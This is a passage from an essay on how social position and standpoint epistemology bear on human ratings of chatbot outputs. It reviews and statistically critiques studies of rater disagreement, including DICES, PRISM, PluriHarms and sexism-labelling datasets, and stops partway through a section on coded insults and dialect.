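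To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters in the UK into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, on each of which earlier raters had split two to one. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to say whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition.

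Pairs of raters agreed 74% of the time in the first group, 94% in the second and 73% in the third. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The short definition evidently did not increase agreement. The third group disagreed about much the same posts as the first, so the researchers think its members relied on their own opinions. An instruction to be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" is even shorter than that definition, which supports Coyne's point about fragmentation.

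The high agreement in the second group shows that people can learn to apply a rule, but the rule could still leave out some form of hatred. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least let outsiders see and challenge the view behind the labels. They also warn that whoever writes the guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalised people take no part.

Prescriptive annotation fits the extension model well, and descriptive annotation is a natural way to learn a community's views. Standpoint theory is harder to match to either. Röttger and colleagues say that a highly subjective task like hate speech detection has "no single objective truth", so a rater's opinion counts as one more survey response. A standpoint theorist thinks the rater might have noticed something real that the other raters and the guidelines missed.

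### Four questions about one joke

Suppose a user in Britain asks a chatbot for a line to read at a leaving party for Ania, a Polish accountant. It suggests, "We'll miss Ania. Who's going to fix the boiler now?" The joke plays on a stereotype of Polish immigrants as plumbers and builders. It might be mocking people who believe the stereotype, or it might just be repeating it. A developer could ask raters at least four things about the joke.

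When the question is "Does it offend you?", each rater is the best authority on her own reaction, so nobody can correct her by pointing to a gold label. But her answer is weak evidence of anyone else's reaction. To learn how Polish people in Britain feel about the joke, the developer would need to ask a good sample of them.

A rater who answers "Would it offend most people?" is making a prediction, which the developer can check against a survey. If 30% of a representative sample say the joke offends them, "yes" was the wrong answer, even if the joke offended the rater. The developer also has to specify which people it means, because most Britons and most Polish people in Britain may react differently.

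A rater may be asked whether an output breaks a written rule, such as "Do not write jokes that rely on a stereotype about a nationality." The designers must settle whether a joke that mocks a stereotype also "relies on" it, but the rater has to recognise the stereotype before she can apply the rule. If she has never heard it, she will find the line about the boiler puzzling and answer "no". A rater's social location may therefore affect whether she answers correctly, even when her task is only to extend the designers' judgement.

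A developer who asks raters whether the system should be allowed to tell the joke is asking for a decision. A Polish rater who dislikes the joke may still think adults should be free to tease their friends, and someone who finds it funny may not want a chatbot repeating it to thousands of offices.

The same rater could answer yes, no, yes and yes to the four questions without contradicting herself. If the developer records only "offensive" or "not offensive", it cannot tell which question she was answering. None of the four questions is about whether the joke does harm, for instance by making it a little harder for Ania's Polish successor to be taken seriously as an accountant.

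### Where standpoint theory applies

Standpoint theory bears most directly on questions like that last one, about harm. The theory can give a reason to trust one group's ratings only when there is something to understand correctly. Coyne says that, according to standpoint epistemology, often only people in the right position can anticipate how a decision will harm them. Many standpoint theorists make a weaker claim, since they think outsiders can sometimes reach the same understanding, but even that is enough reason for a developer to care who its raters are.

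What a rating is meant to establish also affects how many raters of each kind to recruit. A survey of opinion should include groups in proportion to their size. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random pool of 40 people, about the size of InstructGPT's team, has a 45% chance of including none of its members. Their absence would hardly change an estimate of average opinion, but it could make a harm that mainly people in that group recognise much harder to find. Coyne therefore recommends diversity over proportional representation when ratings are evidence about facts.

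Other uses of ratings need other arguments. If a developer wants to know what the British public thinks of the joke, it should include Polish residents because they are part of the public, and a survey without them would be inaccurate even if they had no special insight. A right to decide also does not come from knowing more. A physician may know best what a treatment will do, but the patient still decides whether to have it. People whom a chatbot describes may likewise have a right to a say in what it tells others about them, even if they judge harm no better than anyone else.

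The line between facts and community views is open to dispute. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, with no objective fact to discover, but gives harmfulness as an example of something that might be objective. A standpoint theorist could object that a community's standards may rest on a failure to notice something. A 1960 survey about a manager's remarks to his secretary might have accurately recorded what people found offensive but missed the pattern that women later named sexual harassment. A developer who treated its result as a measure of harm would be mistaken.

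### Ratings with no stable view behind them

A rating can also fail to establish anything because the rater has no settled view. If 80 of 100 raters choose the "inspiration" message and 20 choose the plain one, those 20 may all prefer the plain message, or 60 raters may prefer "inspiration" while the other 40 chose at random, splitting about evenly. Asking everyone again would help to separate the two cases. People with a settled preference for the plain message would mostly choose it again, while about half of those who had picked it at random would switch.

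Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In 2026, researchers looked for both in two public datasets of AI ratings.

One was PRISM, which covers 1,500 people and deliberately includes controversial topics (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying scores of 1 to 100 (*PRISM-X*, 2026). The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm), using their own values and judgement.

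In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which a person rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One rater gave a model's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four other cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and the last looked like a real but unsettled view.

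These cases show that unstable ratings exist but not how common they are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. More than half involved pleasantries or plain factual questions, and only four touched on contested values. Someone who doesn't care how a chatbot greets her may still have firm views about a joke at her expense.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so the team compared seven pairs of similar requests. It judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. On those, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. Gaps that large occurred in 5% of comparisons for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored at 100 and 0. In the other four pairs, the team judged one request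 clearly worse, such as one asking for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In about 8% of those comparisons, raters scored the request judged worse more than 15 points lower than the other. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from raters reasonably reading the requests differently than the researcher did.

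The team's headline result is that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but its detailed figures suggest a smaller effect. The team repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict, drawing from all raters, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to add the two comparisons together. Some of the 17 changes may also have little to do with consistency, since using only the less consistent raters also changed labels.

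The team's measure of consistency has a further problem. The team grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm, and counted a rater as inconsistent if her scores within a theme varied nearly as much as her scores for a random set of prompts. But Li and colleagues had built the dataset to run from harmless requests to plainly harmful ones. A rater who gives 5 to a question about how to report child abuse and 95 to a request for help in committing it will have good reason for scores that vary widely within the theme, while one who scores everything about child abuse at 90 will look very consistent. This might explain why the consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Filtering raters by this measure could remove people who know a subject well enough to draw distinctions within it.

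The direct comparisons do not have this flaw, and they are enough reason to check for instability before treating a disagreement as a difference of standpoint. If Polish and other raters differ by 20 points on the boiler joke, but rewording the question often moves the same person's score by 20 points, a gap between a few raters from each group means very little. The team found that raters' demographic traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. In a large sample, such instability should therefore obscure a real group difference more often than it creates a false one, but in a pool with four members of the relevant group, it could easily do either.

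A developer can repeat some items in different words and check whether the difference between groups remains. If it does, that doesn't show that a group is right, since people can hold a prejudice consistently. A changed answer also doesn't always mean that the rater had no view. A woman who joined one of the discussions that led to the term "sexual harassment" might have rated the same remark by her manager as harmless in January and harmful in June. If the developer repeats the items within days and asks raters to explain any change, it is less likely to mistake what a rater has learned for noise.

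## How far social position predicts ratings

If standpoint theory is right, people in different social positions should judge at least some AI outputs differently. If they don't, a developer has no reason to expect that changing the mix of raters will produce better knowledge. A difference between two groups would not, however, show that either is better at spotting harm. Testing for such differences requires many people from each group to judge the same outputs.

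### Group differences in DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Google, recruited 123 people in the US for *DICES Dataset*. Each person judged the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most rating projects collect only three to five judgements per conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White).

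Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". The ratings were 33% "unsafe", just over 60% "safe", and the rest "unsure".

The researchers dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. The published counts show that this removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. These differences don't make the filter unfair, since some groups may have contained more careless people. But *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. Someone then checked each flagged rater's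 answers by hand, but the filter may still have removed some raters who had real differences of view.

Aroyo and colleagues compared how much raters within each racial group agreed with one another. On a standard reliability coefficient, Latine raters agreed significantly more than the other groups. On two simpler measures, one of which is the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, White raters agreed significantly more than others and multiracial raters significantly less. The simpler measures do not correct for chance, so White raters may have scored higher partly because they gave the most common answer, "safe", more often. Agreement within a group also does not show whether its ratings differ from those of other groups.

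Google's own safety experts labelled the same conversations, and the expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% the reverse happened. Occupation is a social location too, but these experts also write the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying stricter rules rather than noticing more.

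### Combinations of race, gender and age

One conversation shows the kind of difference that standpoint theory predicts. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 White raters (36%). Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap. However, they chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap this wide on up to about seven of the 350 conversations. Chance is still a less convincing explanation here than it would be for a conversation about a subject unrelated to race.

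To look for patterns across all the data, the same researchers added a companion set of 990 conversations rated by people in India and the US. Together the two sets had 252 raters and about 100,000 judgements. The researchers used multilevel models, which give each rater and each conversation a separate baseline, because some raters flag a lot whatever they read and nearly everyone flags certain conversations. Without these baselines, the analysis would count 350 judgements from one severe rater as 350 independent pieces of evidence about her group.

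In the model that allowed for combinations of traits, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. Together they did. East Asian women flagged fewer conversations than East Asian men, while White and South Asian women flagged more than the men in their groups, although the evidence for South Asian women was less certain. Younger raters flagged more than older ones. (One passage of the paper gives the opposite direction for age, but its table, figure and discussion all agree on this one.)

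The paper also misinterprets its own table when it states that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations unsafe. The figure comes from one term (0.465), which adjusts for being both East Asian and a woman. A comparison with White men must also include the separate terms for being East Asian (0.874) and being a woman (1.274). Multiplying all three gives a ratio of 0.52 for the first batch of ratings. For the 350 conversations in the US study, a further term for East Asian raters (2.023) raises the ratio to about 1.05, which means almost no difference from White men.

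Such estimates are uncertain when groups are small. The study had 24 East Asian raters, and the plausible range for the 0.465 term runs from 0.23, a very large effect, to 0.93, almost no effect. For the ten Indigenous raters, the model's estimated chance of flagging a conversation rose 33 points, from 20% when experts had rated it benign to 53% when experts had rated it extreme, compared with 11 points for White raters. The steeper rise might reflect a real sensitivity to serious harm, but two or three unusual raters could also have produced much of it.

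Demographic information added little to the overall fit. A model that used only which person was rating which conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variance in ratings, or how widely they spread around their average. Adding race, gender, age, education and the batch raised this to 60.4%, and allowing for combinations of traits did not raise it further. The paper gives a separate figure of 28% for the added information alone, but this includes the batch, which had some of the largest effects. Raters with the same demographic profile still differed from one another almost as much as raters in general.

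### Predicting what one person will say

A different test is whether knowing a rater's group helps to predict her next label. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tried this with 5,002 American raters, who had each judged whether about 22 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan were toxic. They started with a language model that had a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that person's labels. They then added a layer shared by all raters in the same group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

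Extra layers can improve a model just by giving it more parameters to fit the data. As a control, the researchers also tested groups made up of randomly assigned raters. In predicting women's labels, the original model scored 62.23 out of 100, the model with real gender groups 62.25, and the one with random groups 62.41. None of the four attributes produced a statistically significant gain over the original model, and the real groups never did significantly better than the random ones.

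The paper's title refers to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a fact about her group. For example, someone who assumed from the group percentages that every Black rater flagged the lynching conversation and no White rater did would be wrong about seven Black raters and nine White ones, a third of the total.

Orlikowski and colleagues have not shown that groups rate alike, because group averages can differ even when membership is a poor guide to any one person's ratings. Their starting model was also given examples of each person's labels. A developer hiring new raters has no such examples, and the researchers accept that group membership can then help as a rough first guess. They did not test race or combinations of attributes, and most of the comments were not specifically about the groups they studied. They expected group information to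 be more useful when the content is about the groups being studied.

### Sexism ratings and the 8% figure

One might expect women and men to judge sexism differently. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, examined 348 people who had labelled English-language tweets as sexist or not. Each person read about 57 tweets. The most lenient rater flagged 10.5% of the tweets they read as sexist, and the most severe flagged 93%. Chance would usually put a rater with the average rate of about 42% between 29% and 55%, so it cannot account for the extremes. However, each group of six raters saw different tweets, so some of the spread must reflect differences between the tweets.

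The researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by how often they flagged tweets and how often they agreed with the majority. The 75 people in the most lenient cluster flagged 22% of tweets on average, the 224 in the middle cluster 44%, and the 49 in the most severe cluster 64%. No single demographic variable predicted who fell into which cluster. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), ethnicity scored 0.13, and gender and age each scored below 0.07.

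This is good evidence that how readily people label tweets sexist depends mostly on the individual rather than on demographics. It is weaker evidence that women and men find the same tweets sexist, because two people can each flag 40% of the tweets without flagging the same ones. The researchers also tested demographic variables one at a time, so a combination such as gender and ethnicity might still matter.

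To support their approach, they cite their own earlier finding that demographics explain roughly 8% of the variance in sexism labels. It comes from *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025), which uses English and Spanish tweets from the same collection. The abstract makes this claim, but the results section attributes the 8% to "demographic variables and residual error" together, and the reported variances suggest that none of it belongs to demographics. The model estimated a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 for language. A model of this type also assumes a fixed random variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Dividing each by the total of 42.85 gives 79% for tweets, 13% for raters, under 1% for language and 8% for the random part.

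So the paper does not show how much variance demographics explain, but it does estimate particular effects. Gender and age made no significant difference. With other traits held equal, Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters of calling a tweet sexist, and raters in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of raters in Europe. If the two effects multiply, as the model assumes, a Black rater in Africa would have about 0.3 times the odds of a White rater in Europe, compared with 5.5 times for a Black rater in Europe. A developer that recruited Black raters without asking where they lived could therefore end up with either more or fewer tweets labeled sexist.

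Individual differences were large by comparison. Among raters with the same demographic profile, one who was a standard deviation more severe than average had about ten times the average rater's odds of flagging the same tweet.

### How a clear gap can explain almost nothing

These results seem to conflict, since some studies find significant group differences and others find that groups predict very little. Both can be true of the same data. Suppose two equally large groups judge the same items, and group A flags 50% of them while group B flags 41%. The overall rate is 45.5%, and each group is 4.5 percentage points away from it. The share of the variance in single judgements that group membership explains is then

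0.045² / (0.455 × 0.545) ≈ 0.0020 / 0.248 ≈ 0.8%

With enough raters, the nine-point gap is still statistically clear. If flag rates within each group vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the gap is about 14 points with four raters per group, 4 points with 52 and 1.3 points with 500. A nine-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance with four raters per group, noticeable with 52 and beyond reasonable doubt with 500. Having each person judge more items would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which people are in the pool.

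Knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict an individual label in this example. Someone who always guesses "not flagged" will be right 54.5% of the time. That is still the best guess for group B, and for group A either guess is right half the time, so knowing the group leaves the success rate at 54.5%. Similarly, a computer model could predict no better when given a rater's gender, even though women and men differed on average.

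Effects in real datasets seem to be about this size. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets, among 1,062 candidates, that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity significantly improved a statistical model's fit in six of the eight. On average, it reduced the variance between raters by 5.25%. Adding raters' cultural region, a grouping of countries by their answers to a global survey of values, reduced it by about the same amount. But variance between raters is only part of the total variance in judgements. If it makes up 13% of the total, as in the sexism data, a 5.25% reduction in it is about 0.7% of the total.

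Even an effect this small can change the label when raters are almost evenly split on an output. If 55% of group A and 46% of group B would flag a particular reply, a majority vote among 101 raters would flag it 84% of the time with raters drawn from A and 21% of the time with raters drawn from B. Developers train on the merged label, so the composition of a pool can affect training even when social position explains little of the variance in ratings.

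### Differences concentrated on some texts

An average gap also doesn't show which items raters disagree about. The 50% and 41% in the example could come from a small disagreement about every item or an almost total disagreement about one item in ten.

| Case | Items | Group A flags | Group B flags | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap spread evenly | All | 50% | 41% | 0.8% |
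| Gap concentrated | One tenth | 95% | 5% | 81% |
| Gap concentrated | Other nine tenths | 45% | 45% | 0% |

Under standpoint theory, a social location should help with some questions and not others, which is closer to the concentrated case. A study that reports only average severity could miss this pattern. The ratings of the lynching conversation fall between the extremes, with race explaining about 11% of the variance among its Black and White raters.

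Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such patterns by combining raters' traits with more than 300 text features, such as the number of slurs, in four English-language datasets on hateful, toxic or offensive language. They had up to 5,264 possible effects to test, and some would look important by chance. They therefore used a method that shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, then examined the effects that remained.

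In two of the datasets, no rater trait remained a predictor of ratings on its own. The original researchers had reported differences between demographic groups in one of these datasets, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the differences may have vanished because the new analysis gave each rater a separate baseline. The remaining predictors were mostly features of the texts and some combinations of text and rater traits. Hateful words, for instance, affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'.

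The third dataset had enough ratings to test whether such findings replicate. The researchers randomly split its raters into two groups with similar backgrounds that had judged the same texts, and analysed each group separately. About 40% of the surviving effects combined a rater's characteristics with the vocabulary of the text. In one, women appeared to give higher ratings to texts containing slurs about prostitution. Roughly half of all the surviving effects appeared in both groups. For the rest, a developer who had hired a different but demographically similar pool would have reached a different conclusion.

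In the fourth dataset, the traits that most reliably remained predictive were whether a rater was comfortable seeing a particular comment and whether she thought a website should remove it. These predict toxicity ratings well but do little to explain them, since they are nearly the same judgement as the rating itself. One apparent effect of religion arose by chance, because texts with many misspellings and slang words went to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

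*Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), suggests that how far social position predicts ratings depends on what people are rating. They report group differences in judgements of hate speech and toxicity, but no consistent ones in less socially charged tasks such as deciding how similar two words are. They also cite a finding that raters answer inconsistently about a quarter of the time, which limits how well any trait could predict a single label.

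Images may divide people more. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces a dataset of safety ratings by a large pool of people for images that AI systems generated from 1,000 prompts. It compares groups defined by ethnicity, gender and age together, and finds that the ratings of Black men of Generation X had the lowest average correlation with those of other groups. The paper calls demographics "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints" in this area and describes the differences as dependent on context, so the effect could be small for most images and large for a few. Saakyan and colleagues, who included this dataset among their eight, estimate that roughly 10% of items across the datasets are culturally sensitive. They count an item as culturally sensitive if a pool of raters chosen without regard to culture would probably label it safe but raters with a particular set of cultural values would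 not.

### Recruiting by demographic category

Hiring one or two people from each group is a poor way to find out what the group thinks. In DICES, 70% of Black raters flagged the lynching conversation. If the only Black respondent in Anthropic's survey of regular raters had judged that conversation and been as likely to flag it, there would have been a 30% chance that she did not. With the same 70 to 30 split, a majority vote among 15 Black raters would match the group's majority view about 95% of the time. A closer split would require more raters to reach the same accuracy.

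Fifteen raters from each of five groups make 75 judgements per output, far more than most developers pay for. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting more people and, if money is short, giving each fewer items. Maurer and colleagues would be selective, for example by having many women from different backgrounds judge texts that contain slurs against women. This requires a developer to know in advance which outputs will divide people. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models trained on existing ratings can help identify items on which cultural groups disagree, although the models could not reliably replace the raters.

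Aroyo and colleagues say they used demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. A rater pool balanced by race and age can still lack the relevant experience, such as disability in the case of the welcome message. A weak demographic effect may therefore mean either that the categories were too crude or that social location matters less than standpoint theory implies.

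The achievement thesis makes the evidence even harder to interpret. If only some members of a group achieve a standpoint, standpoint theorists should expect wide disagreement within groups, but so should critics who think group membership hardly matters. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to record raters' experiences and how they have thought about them, then check whether those with the relevant understanding agree with one another more than they agree with the rest of their group.

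## When a different rating is a better one

In the DICES study, Black raters flagged the lynching conversation about twice as often as White raters did. Anyone who claims that they also judged it better needs an argument. One built from standpoint theory goes as follows:

1. Recognising some harms in an AI system's output takes knowledge of a group's circumstances.
2. Members of that group have this knowledge more often than other raters do.
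3. A rating can express the knowledge.
4. Ordinary aggregation, such as a majority vote in a pool where the group is small, loses it.
5. So developers should give members' ratings of those outputs more weight.

The conclusion applies only to outputs that could cause harms of this kind. The developer's task design affects whether raters can express what they know in a label and how much of that knowledge remains when labels are combined. But no design would help if the knowledge didn't exist, or if group members had no more of it than anyone else.

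### Harms that take particular knowledge to notice

In the mid-2010s, antisemites on social media began putting three pairs of brackets around surnames to mark people as Jewish. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a list of journalists who cover banking, and the chatbot copies a list from a web page that marks some names this way. A rater who doesn't know the code will see a formatting error and label the output harmless, however carefully she reads it.

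The first premise is therefore true of at least some outputs. But being Jewish is only one way to learn the code. The people who invented it recognise it too, and so would a content moderator who had read their forums for a year. In 2016 the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism, added the brackets to its public database of hate symbols, so a rater can now look them up.

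Other harms arise only when someone acts on an output. Advice to save three months' living expenses is sensible for most people. But in the United States in 2025, a single person could lose Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled and older people with little money, by holding more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets. Claimants and welfare lawyers have good reason to know about the limit. Most other raters would probably mark the advice as helpful.

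Raters can recognise many harms without such background. Almost anyone can see what is wrong with a familiar slur or with instructions for poisoning a neighbour.

### Where an advantage could come from

Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a philosophical essay on how to conduct inquiry, gives three reasons why oppressed people tend to know more about oppression. They have more informative experiences of it, stronger incentives to understand it, and access to other people who know about it. The essay's example is whether a remark is a microaggression, a small slight that expresses a prejudice, often unintentionally.

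Suppose a British Asian woman who grew up in Leeds is told "Your English is so good". Someone who overhears it once will probably think the speaker was being kind. The woman may have heard it 50 times, always from people who had seen her face before they heard her speak, while her white friends from Leeds may never have heard it. She and her relatives can compare experiences, so they have more evidence about the remark than the bystander does, and that evidence points to an assumption that no single instance would reveal.

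Incentives are a less certain source of knowledge. If overlooking a hostile remark can do someone serious harm and suspecting an innocent one does them little, it makes sense for them to be suspicious. They will then notice more real slights but also raise more false alarms. So a strong motive can explain why a group flags more outputs, but it doesn't show that the group is better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

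Better concepts can also help a rater see a pattern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how feminists developed a clearer understanding of violence against women, until people in some parts of the world stopped accepting it as a normal part of marriage. It also discusses Collins's "controlling images", stereotypes that make a group's subordination seem natural, such as the "Mammy", a Black servant devoted to the white family she works for. If a chatbot writes a story about a cheerful Black housekeeper who has no life of her own, a rater who knows the stereotype may recognise it, while another sees a warm portrait of a loyal employee. Collins thinks such images influence everyone's thinking, including that of Black women, so being a Black woman is not enough on its own to give a rater the concept.

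Familiarity with two social worlds can also make a rating better. The Black feminist writer bell hooks said of growing up on the edge of a small town in Kentucky, "We looked both from the outside in and from the inside out." A Polish accountant in a British office may know both why her colleagues find the boiler joke affectionate and how it sounds to someone whose qualifications people keep doubting. Her colleagues have not needed to learn how it sounds to her.

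Uma Narayan warns that this double vision has a "dark side". People may cope with living in two worlds by keeping them apart, or by imitating the dominant group and suppressing their own point of view. The accountant might have learned to laugh at such jokes at work, and might then rate them as harmless. The philosopher Fraser, in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, says that academics who write on the subject are acutely aware of how oppression can damage people as knowers. So the second premise is a claim about the balance between what a position helps people see and what it keeps them from seeing, and that balance could differ from one kind of output to another.

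### Dror's objection

In 2022 the philosopher Lidal Dror asked whether any of this gives oppressed people an advantage in principle. He accepts that they tend to have more relevant experience and more motivation, but these are contingent facts about how people's lives usually go. An outsider who listened, read and paid attention could come to know what makes a form of oppression wrong, and some members of the group lack the relevant experience. His one exception is claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like. For everything else, he thinks privileged people have no in-principle excuse for their ignorance and are often to blame for it.

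The argument about ratings can survive this objection because its second premise is only that members know something "more often". Dror accepts that tendency, and a tendency is enough for a developer choosing between two strangers. His objection matters more for how a developer should recruit. According to the essay from Cardiff University, an inquirer who knows only that one person belongs to an oppressed group and another does not should ask the member. Once she learns about their actual experiences, that information largely replaces what she could infer from group membership. The essay describes two members of the same racial minority, only one of whom has suffered discrimination. The other may have recently arrived from a country where their race was no disadvantage, or grown up rich enough to avoid the usual consequences. On questions about oppression, the inquirer should prefer the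 one who has experienced discrimination.

As an invented example, suppose a group makes up 2% of the population, and 60% of its members recognise a coded insult, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 12 of the 20 members will recognise it, and so will 98 of the 980 others. If the developer recruits by membership, 40% of its raters will miss the insult. If it gives all 1,000 people a short test instead, it will find 110 who recognise the insult, only 12 of whom belong to the group.

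However, the developer can only write such a test if it already knows the code. If nobody at the company has heard of a harm, the developer has to choose raters without knowing what they should be able to recognise, and a group whose members are six times as likely to notice the harm is the better choice. Social location can also stand in for experiences a company can't properly ask about, such as being hit by a partner, which few contractors would want to tell a client about.

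The philosopher Rebecca Kukla offers a stronger reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people can best perceive certain aspects of reality only when they are in certain social positions. On this view, the woman from Leeds may hear condescension in a voice as directly as a musician hears a wrong note, while an outsider would have to reach the same judgement by inferring it from a list of signs. An outsider might still learn to hear it directly, since musicians train their ears.

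In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) ask whether oppression can bring an affective advantage as well as an epistemic one. If people sometimes notice a wrong through anger or unease before they can explain it, a rater's discomfort might be evidence about an output. A developer would still have to find out how often that discomfort is reliable.

### The bias paradox, in philosophy and in measurement

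If all knowledge depends on the knower's position, it is hard to see how anyone could judge one position better than another. Helen Longino and Susan Hekman both raised this problem, which philosophers call the bias paradox. Standpoint theorists deny that there is a neutral place from which to compare positions, yet they rank some above others. If they gave up the ranking, they would be left with what Longino calls "multiple and incompatible knowledge positions", and a developer would have no reason to prefer one group's labels to another's.

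The philosopher Kristina Rolin replies that the paradox rests on the mistaken assumption that a standard for fair comparison needs basic beliefs that are independent of anyone's social position. In practice, people who disagree can start from claims that none of them has any reason to doubt at that moment. These claims are socially situated too, and someone may challenge them later, but they are enough to test a disputed claim. Two raters who disagree about the boiler joke may both accept that the stereotype of the Polish plumber exists, and that a joke harms a colleague if it makes people take her less seriously at work. They can then look for evidence that this joke has that effect.

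Rolin's reply works only where the raters share assumptions. If one rater thinks a joke is harmless whenever the speaker means well, evidence about how it affects a Polish accountant's career won't change his mind. He and the other rater disagree about what harm is, and learning more about Polish people's circumstances may not settle that.

The same problem arises when researchers try to measure which raters are more accurate. Suppose two groups judge 100 outputs, and the researchers take each group's majority view. Members of the affected group, the in-group, flag 50 outputs. Everyone else, the out-group, flags 30 of the same outputs and ten different ones, so the groups disagree about 30 outputs. Whichever group's labels the researchers treat as the truth, that group scores 100% and the other scores 70%. Agreement is symmetrical, so researchers can't tell from these scores which group is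 mistaken.

If a study took the in-group's labels as ground truth, a finding that in-group raters were more accurate would be circular. Ordinary practice has the same problem, because a pool drawn mostly from the out-group makes in-group raters look inaccurate whenever they disagree with the majority.

Counting flags doesn't show whose ratings are better either. Suppose some independent standard shows that 20 of the 100 outputs are harmful. One rater flags 18 of those and eight harmless ones, while another flags the same 18 and 40 harmless ones. Both catch 90% of the harmful outputs. Including the two harmful outputs they each miss, the first rater makes ten mistakes and the second makes 42, so only the first is good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

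### Checks that do not rely on the same raters

For some outputs, facts about usage can provide the independent standard. A database of hate symbols, or a large collection of posts that use an expression, can show whether a rater has read the expression correctly. This works well for the triple brackets but would help less with the word "inspiration", because knowing how people use a word does not settle whether a particular use does harm.

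A developer can also ask raters to predict harm that users will report. Suppose 200 disabled employees receive the message calling them an inspiration, and 70 of them (35%) later say they would rather not have received it. Raters who predicted 30% were more accurate than raters who predicted 5%, whatever either group thought of the message. The recipients must be different people from the raters, or the test becomes circular again.

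Researchers need to choose the outcome carefully. *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations, gives an example from medicine. If researchers measure patients' health by the cost of their care, falling costs look like an improvement, but costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor. Similarly, complaints about a chatbot would fall if the people it insulted stopped using it.

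A researcher can also give raters the context they lacked and see who changes their mind. If out-group raters learn about the $2,000 limit and then agree that the savings advice is harmful, the original gap reflected a difference in knowledge. If they understand the limit and still call the advice helpful, the disagreement has another source. Raters may also change their answers because they infer from the explanation what the researcher wants. To test for this, the researcher could give some raters an equally confident explanation that is irrelevant or false. If those ratings move just as far, the change shows only that raters are compliant.

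### Coded insults, dialect and reclaimed slurs

In-group raters can flag coded insults that others miss, such as the triple brackets. But many groups talk among themselves in ways that someone who knows the group should often flag less than an outsider would.

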